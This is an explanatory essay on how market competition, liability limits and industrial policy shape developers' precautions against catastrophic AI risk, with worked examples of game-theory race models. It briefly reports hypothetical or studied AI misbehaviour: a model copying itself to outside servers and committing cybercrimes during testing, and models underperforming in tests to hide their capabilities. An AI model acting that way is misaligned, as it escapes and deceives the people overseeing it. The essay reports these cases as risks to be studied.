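# How competition and industrial policy affect attention to catastrophic AI risks

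## How competition and industrial policy can discourage precaution

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers compete on price, performance and how soon they can release the next model. Governments treat AI as a strategic industry and support it with industrial policy, which uses public spending, procurement, trade rules and regulation to strengthen a chosen industry. Many researchers worry that both competition and industrial policy leave companies and governments with too little reason to spend time and money guarding against harms that are unlikely but very large.

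A catastrophic risk here means a low-probability harm of very large scale, such as mass deaths or the disabling of essential systems. Such harm could come from loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot promptly stop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Harm could also come from misuse, where people use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

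The remaining worry is theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, which lets anyone download and run these open-weight models. The term "security risk" covers theft, misuse, and AI systems that themselves break into computers.

### Why a developer may spend too little

A catastrophe at a frontier developer would mostly hurt people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-makers an externality. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. A business whose AI coding agent wrecks its systems can stop buying from the developer, which then loses sales even if no court gets involved. Third parties can't respond this way, so the developer's incentive to protect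 them has to come almost entirely from liability law. That incentive is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damages it owes.

A hypothetical example shows how much the limit on a company's losses can matter. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and can lose no more than that. A precaution such as a few more months of testing would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the delay would cost $2 billion.

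| | The public | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected benefit of cutting the chance by 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result | gain of $8 billion | loss of $1.5 billion |

So the company declines the precaution, even though its total benefit to everyone is five times its cost and nobody in this example is reckless or misinformed. The company would accept the delay only if the company were worth at least $2 trillion, because a thousandth of that is $2 billion, the cost of the delay.

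The table also counts the $2 billion as a cost to the public, an assumption that favors the company. If customers go to a rival during the delay, the rival gains part of what the company loses, and the public loses less than $2 billion. But the rival may also release something just as dangerous. If its release cancels half of the reduction in risk, the expected public benefit falls to $5 billion and the company's to $0.25 billion, which gives the company even less reason to wait. This can easily lead to a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their precautions because the others do or might. Game theorists have studied such races with formal models.

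Trout reports a complication in the theory, found by the economist T. Randolph Beard. When a company with limited assets spends money on care, some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims, so the company gets its precautions at a discount. For rare disasters the discount is tiny. In the example it is about $2 million, because the company would have lost the $2 billion anyway only if the catastrophe happened despite the precaution, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance.

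Scholars disagree about how far the ceiling explains what AI companies do. Trout had earlier presented it as the main distortion, but changed position after examining whether companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and on their 2025 finances OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for the money. Trout also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident.

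The point about insurance is fair, but it does not settle the question for the largest harms. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover, and a catastrophe could cause greater losses. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion loss, and neither could American property and casualty insurers, whose combined surplus Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. However, the most a developer can lose depends on how much it is worth. A company worth $3 trillion would accept the precaution in the example, while a start-up worth $60 billion would see an expected benefit of only $60 million.

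Trout gives more weight to the race for market share. Delay hurts a company immediately and almost certainly. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected very fast growth. A start-up that stalls may lose its backers and have to close or be sold, so its managers fear falling behind much more than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. Managers also tend to hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. Safety research costs money up front, and rivals can often copy the results, so the company that pays for it keeps only part of the benefit. No developer would lose its place if all of them slowed down together, which is one argument for pacing, meaning that developers deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep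 up.

Performance is also much easier to measure than safety. More data and computing power have reliably produced more capable models, so developers can roughly predict what spending on them will achieve. To assess safety, developers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between evaluation results and what happens after release. Testers cannot foresee every use, and in experiments some models have performed worse in tests than in other settings, which hides what they can do. In one study, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Computer scientists cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful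 behaviour.

In practice, managers therefore don't have a figure like the worked example's "2 in 1,000". A manager who wants to defend a delay has to weigh a firm estimate of lost sales against a risk that nobody can reliably quantify. Outsiders know even less, because developers keep much of their test data private. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, can narrow the gap between what outsiders and developers know, but can't resolve the uncertainty that developers themselves face.

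Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers as a sign that competing companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. About 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions. The survey is weak support for Trout's claim, because respondents were judging their field's priorities rather than those of companies, and wanting more safety research does not show that competition caused the shortage.

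### The government's version

Before the next election, a minister can point to growth, new jobs and a lead over a rival country, but not to a disaster that a rule averted, because nobody can prove that it would have happened. The rule's costs, however, fall on identifiable companies, which complain about it.

Industrial policy can tie the government more closely to those companies. *AI Nationalism(s)*, a 2024 essay collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, describes the tools governments now use, from subsidies, tax credits and public purchasing to shared public-private computing projects. Amba Kak writes in the summary that such support often accompanies weak regulation that serves the same ends. She adds that in industries with high start-up costs, governments have typically tried to use the dominant firms as extensions of state power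 instead of regulating them. The state then both promotes and regulates the same firms, and may have staked money, military plans and prestige on a company whose product its own regulators might need to stop. A national government can also override rules made by other authorities. In the United States, for example, federal law can override state laws through preemption.

The AI Now Institute mostly criticizes concentrated private power and doubtful public benefit, and says much less about catastrophes. Its essays support the claim that promotion of AI and light regulation occur together, but whether this combination increases catastrophic risk is a separate question. One plausible link is what economists call "charity hazard", in which the expectation of a government rescue limits what a company stands to lose. Trout counts it among the standard reasons why firms take too little care. A developer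 that its government regards as a national asset has more reason than most to expect a rescue.

Rivalry between states can also discourage precaution. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if the speed gained produces a lasting lead, regulation greatly slows innovation, and being ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer overall.

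### Incentives that favour precaution

Abiri rejects all three premises. The reply to the last is the most important because it appeals to a state's own interest in security. Officials want speed because they have rivals, but those rivals can also misuse or steal what the country's companies build. On this view, a country that drops its safeguards gives its adversaries better tools for information warfare, makes biological weapons easier to develop, and moves faster towards systems it cannot control. Abiri also doubts that any lead would last, noting that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

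Abiri's argument has weaknesses. A narrow lead can make officials more anxious to hurry, even if Abiri thinks they should conclude otherwise. Abiri also acknowledges that much of the research behind the claim that regulation can help innovation concerns environmental rules, so applying it to frontier AI relies on an analogy. Still, even a government that cares only about national power has a security reason to want well-tested models and well-guarded weights.

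Customers want reliability, and competition can serve that wish. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, for instance travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

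$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the effective amount of safety training data, $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures how much errors add to costs, and $\beta$ how quickly more data reduces them. An agency's profit rises when its own costs fall and when its rivals' costs go up, more so the more alike their services are. Competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. The supplier of the model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the value its safety work creates.

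So competition does not necessarily reduce safety. But Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that extra training data predictably reduces. That fits Trout's distinction. A company wins customers by stopping its chatbot from making things up, but has little to show them for halving a remote chance of disaster.

Reputation reaches further, because a disaster at one company can ruin the business of all. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 the American nuclear industry met a public and regulatory backlash that slowed its growth, and after Fukushima in 2011 Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Every AI developer thus has a stake in the conduct of the others. The trouble, as Trout points out, is that a shared reputation invites free-riding, since a careless company benefits from the good name that careful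 ones pay for. Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own together. Premiums would turn a remote loss into a yearly bill. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research.)

Even without insurance, the richest companies have assets to lose if they are held liable for harm, and some developers advertise their caution. If staff, customers or the public reward precautions, competitors may raise theirs to keep up, which people in the industry call a race to the top. Developers usually set out their precautions in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Companies would be unlikely to do this if every incentive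 discouraged precaution, but a written policy requires little of a company until it delays a product.

### What experts think of the balance

Bengio and colleagues list market failure as one of four broad obstacles to managing AI risks. They argue that private companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Companies that invest heavily in prevention may lose ground to those that put speed first, and countries face the same trade-off, especially when they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. It is also unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because victims may struggle to connect a harm to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. Bengio and colleagues word their claims cautiously throughout, writing that market dynamics "may" create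 a mismatch and that firms "may" face a disadvantage. They synthesize arguments from the literature and do not measure how large the effect is.

The most relevant quantitative source is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025; 214 people finished all three. One of the 24 risks covered was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 68 declared expertise in this one. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm,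 from negligible to catastrophic, for the period 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and at about 7 percent if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This is one of the largest falls in the study. One respondent's comment may explain it. The respondent said that developers themselves would like to avoid an AI Three Mile Island, and that small nudges from government might be enough to get them to cooperate, but was less sure about rivalry between countries.

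Saeri and colleagues give three reasons for caution about these percentages: their panel consists of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy; worried people may be more likely to volunteer; and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold is also low, at a hundredth of the loss in the worked example above, and some written comments mention a threshold of $20 billion, so some respondents may have had a different scale in mind. Competition is more a cause of harm than a harm itself, so an AI-assisted attack that resulted from a rushed release could count under competitive dynamics and again under weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts, whatever their specialism, named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

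The study shows that people who know the subject take the incentive seriously and think moderate efforts would weaken it, but it cannot establish that competition caused any particular company or government to drop a precaution. That would require looking at the decisions those companies and governments made.

### Four questions for judging a case

1. Did the people who made the decision give competition as the reason? Their word is evidence, but only up to a point. A company that wanted to drop a precaution anyway can blame a rival, and Abiri argues that firms and officials use talk of a race strategically in just this way. A company that did give in to a rival may prefer to mention something else.

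2. Does the timing fit? A change soon after a rival's release, or just before a planned launch, fits the claim better than one that was under way before the pressure began. Since somebody in this industry releases something nearly every month, a coincidence in time is easy to find and proves little alone.

3. Did comparable actors under the same pressure act differently? If one developer delays a model and another in a similar position does not, competition cannot be the whole explanation, and the difference probably lies in leadership, finances or beliefs.

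4. Is there another explanation? The decision-makers may sincerely believe that the risk is small. If the precaution in the worked example cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 10,000, its expected public benefit would be $1 billion against a cost of $2 billion, and declining it would be the right choice for everybody. New technical evidence can move an honest estimate by that much. In national policy a change of government may be enough, since the new ministers may have opposed the rule all along, whatever other countries were doing.

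## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

In the earlier example, the company that turned down a $2 billion delay treated its rivals' behaviour as fixed, but real rivals react to each other. Game theorists account for this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than another set of choices would. Three models, published between 2013 and 2026, apply this idea to AI developers who can go faster by being less careful. In all three, developers take the risk even though a catastrophe would hurt them too, so the results don't depend on capped liability.

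### The fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and then picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, whatever precautions the losers took.

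A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much a team's capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When $\mu$ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, so skimping on safety gains little. When $\mu$ is close to zero, skimping on safety decides the race.

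Take two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at total safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent, and since a safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, it gains 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. So the cut pays. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. At that point winning is worth only half as much, because half of all wins end in disaster, and a further cut gains exactly what it costs. The general formula is

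$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with total safety whenever $\mu$ is at least $en$.

The two teams' cuts cancel out, so each still wins half the time. But the chance of disaster is now 50 percent, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of $s = c/(en - e + 1)$, which is half its capability with two teams and $e = 1$. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can work out whether overtaking is worthwhile. Call the stronger team's lead $\Delta$. To match the leader's score, the weaker team has to lower its safety level to $s - \Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If it doesn't try to overtake, its expected payoff from the leader's success is $s(1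 - e)$. The two options are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
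|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, because a team that would win only one time in five seldom faces the extra danger it adds to its own project. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

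The model's best-known result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which is hard to reconcile with the usual case for transparency. Whether it is worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on the parameter values, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. According to a later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small advantage nearly decides the winner. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone better off. The model therefore gives developers no general reason to hide their progress.

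If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leading developer should take more care as its lead grows and less when it learns that a rival is close. An outsider could check this by comparing how long developers test their models before release with the gap between first and second place on public benchmarks at the time. Testing should also take longer after two companies merge or end a feud. There is no reason to rely on the percentages, because they depend on $\mu$, and nobody has measured how much speed a real developer gains by dropping a precaution.

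### Many firms with limited resources

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe once somebody has it, but also delays its arrival.

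A simplification with invented numbers, rather than the paper's own equations, is enough to follow the argument. Suppose $n$ equal firms are racing for a prize worth $V$. Once one of them reaches AGI there is a chance $h$ of a catastrophe, which costs every firm $L$ no matter who caused it. When AGI arrives, each firm can expect

$$\frac{(1-h)V}{n} - hL$$

If the prize and the loss are both 100, two firms facing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each expect a payoff of $45 - 10 = 35$, while five firms facing a 20 percent chance each expect $16 - 20 = -4$.

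The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of firms because each has more to gain from hurrying. A firm that reaches AGI first wins the whole prize instead of the average share it could otherwise expect. With two equal firms, the difference is half the prize, and with five it is four-fifths. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

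A firm with an expected payoff of −4 would still do worse by leaving the race, because a catastrophe would harm it anyway. If one of the five firms quits and the risk falls to 18 percent, the firm that quit expects −18. Dziuda makes the same point in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The critical market size is the number of firms at which the expected payoff from AGI turns negative. Above it, firms still race even though they would all prefer that nobody developed AGI.

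*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion with a separate model, which treats AGI as an investment and lets each firm choose when to make it. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by doing so.

This would explain why some heads of AI companies spend billions on building advanced AI while warning the public about it and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that such firms may want common rules because they would no longer need to keep up with competitors. That is plausible, but the behaviour has other possible explanations. An executive may believe that AGI is dangerous and that their own company would handle it better than the rest, in which case the expected value of winning is positive and the critical market size does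 not explain the behaviour.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls if the number of firms is below the critical size and rises if it is above. This is probably because firms care about when AGI arrives, as well as who builds it first. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI and want it soon. If they all have more resources, it will come soon anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, the average firm expects to lose when AGI arrives, which gives it some reason to delay. Extra resources weaken that reason, because the industry will reach AGI quickly whatever one firm does.

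A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. The authors also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a competitor, but a slow one, and private firms would have less reason to hurry. A private firm could have a similar effect by committing to go slowly, if its rivals believed it.

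The claim about the number of firms is less secure than it looks, because one of the authors had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has $N$ players choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest choice by any player sets the risk for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, player $i$ wins with probability

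$$\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $x$ is looseness and $\alpha$ measures how much a small advantage counts. Starting from equal positions, the benefit of loosening a little is proportional to $\alpha(N-1)/N^2$. That is $\alpha/4$ for two players and $0.16\alpha$ for five, because one player's small step makes less difference to who wins when there are many others. The cost of a catastrophe doesn't shrink in the same way. So two rivals are the worst case, at least when players value winning less than they fear catastrophe.

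Polborn and the later paper both conclude that a single developer would be safer than two. They disagree about the effect of going from two developers to five, apparently because they make different assumptions about what the winner gets and how. In Polborn's model, all developers finish with a usable technology and then compete with it, and the winning probabilities can be read as market shares. In the later model, the first firm to finish takes the prize. Today's AI industry, where several companies sell comparable models, looks more like Polborn's model. If AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, the later model fits better. Anyone who proposes mergers among AI companies on safety grounds is taking a position on which model fits better.

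The two models also lead to different predictions. In Polborn's equilibrium, every player has the same restrictions, and the most reckless player determines how loose they are. Precautions should therefore converge across companies, even if some are run more cautiously than others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the share of resources that goes to safety should drop across the industry when a new developer enters and total investment stays the same. A believable slowdown by one developer should also lead the others to slow down. If rivals reliably speed up instead, that part of the model is wrong.

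### The price of computing power

Governments that want a national AI industry often subsidise its computing power, and some try to make a rival's more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what such changes in price do to safety. In their model each developer buys computing power at a price $r$ per unit and divides it into an amount $X_p$ for performance and an amount $X_s$ for safety:

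$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. The most important parameter is $\theta$, which describes how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. The paper connects $\theta$ to the "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one.

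A developer's chance of winning, $q$, is its share of the total performance of all developers. If it wins and nobody causes a disaster, it gets 1. Its expected payoff is

$$u = \sigma q - (1 - \sigma)d - r(X_s + X_p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the chance that there is no disaster and $d$ is what a disaster costs the developer. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, so $\sigma$ is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. In the other version only the winner can.

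When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if, and only if,

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

To see why, suppose a fall in prices doubles both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding disaster then change by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose also that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. If $\theta = 2$, that chance falls to about 86 percent, because the added danger from a more powerful system outweighs the extra safety work. If $\theta = 0.5$, it rises to about 91 percent. Expensive computing power therefore makes disaster less likely when $\theta = 2$ and more likely when $\theta = 0.5$.

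Subsidising one developer can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, the others have no real chance of winning. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. A small subsidy can increase the danger because it leaves the race open while making everyone's systems more powerful. The benefit of a huge subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. If the government wants the most capable AI possible, and soon, the favoured developer has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals have dropped out.

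If one developer is better than another at producing performance, and safety gets much harder as performance grows, subsidising the stronger developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because helping the weaker one catch up puts both under pressure. In one of the paper's examples, the stronger developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price. The best policy is then to subsidise the stronger developer if $\theta$ is moderately high, and nobody if it is very high. When $\theta$ is low and any developer can cause the disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because otherwise it cuts back on safety to keep up.

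Jensen and colleagues find that funding the more cautious developer reliably makes a race safer only in an extreme case, where only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does. If their views are closer, subsidizing the cautious developer can lead its rival to drop precautions, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for that. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often safer to fund the less cautious one, because it is more likely to cut corners under pressure and a comfortable lead reduces that pressure. Policymakers shouldn't rely much on these results, which Jensen and colleagues found by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values and which they say are not mathematical proofs.

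Nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for catastrophic risks. The paper cites evidence that a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as the model grows, which points to a low value. But a model that refuses harmful requests may still be hard to control once it can act on its own for days. The prediction could in principle be tested after a large change in chip prices, by checking whether developers' safety spending kept pace with their spending on performance and whether the resulting systems did better or worse in safety evaluations. A subsidy that brought a weaker company level with the leader would allow a sharper test, because both companies should then become less careful if $\theta$ is high.

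### An experiment with paid volunteers

Equilibrium models assume that players calculate well, but people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants through the website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or half in a tie.

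Unsafe also paid more in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

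In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival expects about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 when it is 60 percent and 12 when it is 90 percent. The Safe rival gets 5.4. When the maximum risk is high, both players therefore do best if they trust each other to stay safe, but a player who stays safe alone does very badly.

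The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a 90 percent maximum risk than at 60 percent, and found no difference. They also expected people with a taste for gambling to choose Unsafe more often, and a separate test of risk preferences predicted nothing significant. They added the 10 percent group later, after seeing the first results. Participants in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more than the others, a small to moderate effect. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed, but the regression estimates and the rest of the text agree on it.)

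The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so, in a regression that also accounts for the participant's own last move and position in the race. This looks like a small-scale race to the bottom, but the effect is weaker in a model that accounts for differences in general recklessness between pairs. In that model, among players who were level and had last played Safe, the odds were about a third higher after a rival played Unsafe, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless from the start.

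The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. A safer conclusion is that people respond to what their rival does, and that their own position in the race may matter in some circumstances.

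Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four simple strategies. Always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90 percent, it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. These results match the broad pattern in the data, although the model fits best when players' choices are mostly random.

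The largest gap in the experiment as a test of whether competition reduces precaution is that every player had a rival. Without a group that played alone, or for a smaller prize, it can't show how much Unsafe play the competition caused. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others. People might be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own winnings, or less careful because others would bear the harm.

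### Where the trade-off or the pressure weakens

All the models include a tradeoff between safety and speed, but sometimes there is none. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed, so a developer of such cars has to improve safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues allow for such cases with a low or negative $\theta$, and Tsoy's travel agencies, which paid to make their chatbots more reliable, are an example. Some AI companies say that they also compete on safety.

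Allan Dafoe, who has studied technology races with Trager, answers this objection by suggesting that the word "safety" in these arguments be reserved for the part of safety that does not help a developer win, since competition will lead developers to provide the rest. The question is then how large the neglected part is. For catastrophic risks it is probably large, because customers seldom reward a developer for making a remote disaster less likely.

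Safety research can also spread to rivals. Grace (2023) lists this as one of the ways AI development differs from a simple arms race, because if one party's safety work benefits everyone, going slowly and carefully may be the best choice even for a party acting alone. In the 2013 model, a published technique that halves the speed each team must give up for a given level of safety is mathematically the same as doubling $\mu$. For two bitter rivals that start at $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster then falls from 50 percent to zero if they know nothing about each other's capability, and from 67 to 42 percent if they know everything. A company that paid for the technique would not hurt its position in the race by giving it away, since its rivals would use at least part of the benefit to be safer.

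Sharing capabilities, however, can reduce safety. In the version with full information, the leader's safety depends on its lead, so anything that helps the others catch up makes the leader less careful. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in a later paper on openness in AI development. He thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly good in both the short and the long run, while openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition tighter. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is a safety technique that also makes a better product.

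Competitive pressure also varies. Dafoe describes it as a slope, meaning how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each extra bit of investment in winning while its rival's investment stays the same. If luck alone decides the winner, the slope is flat and nobody has a reason to cut corners. The slope is also nearly flat for a developer so far ahead that it can hardly lose, or so far behind that it can hardly win. It is steepest when two developers are level and investment reliably improves performance.

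In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer gains less from improving its performance as the gap between the two developers widens. When they perform equally well, a 1 percent improvement adds 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. When one is nine times as good as the other, the same improvement adds 0.09 points for either of them, and when one is ninety-nine times as good, it adds 0.01. One therefore can't judge much about the pressure on each company from the number of companies in a market without also knowing how close they are. The race is also a poor explanation if a developer with a long and secure lead cuts its testing short.

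This is in some tension with how people behave in contests. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which participants often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low. Both can be true because the slope measures what a small extra effort achieves, which is almost nothing for a developer far behind. A gamble that might close the whole gap at once could still appeal to that developer, particularly a start-up that will run out of money if it stays where it is. A distant follower might therefore give up or become reckless, depending on whether such a gamble exists.

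*The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the follower in a race agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. When being first is very valuable, the pact holds only if the gap between the two is moderate. A follower that is close behind presumably wants too much in return for giving up, and the leader has little reason to share discoveries with one too far behind to pose a threat.

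## Company promises to hold back dangerous models

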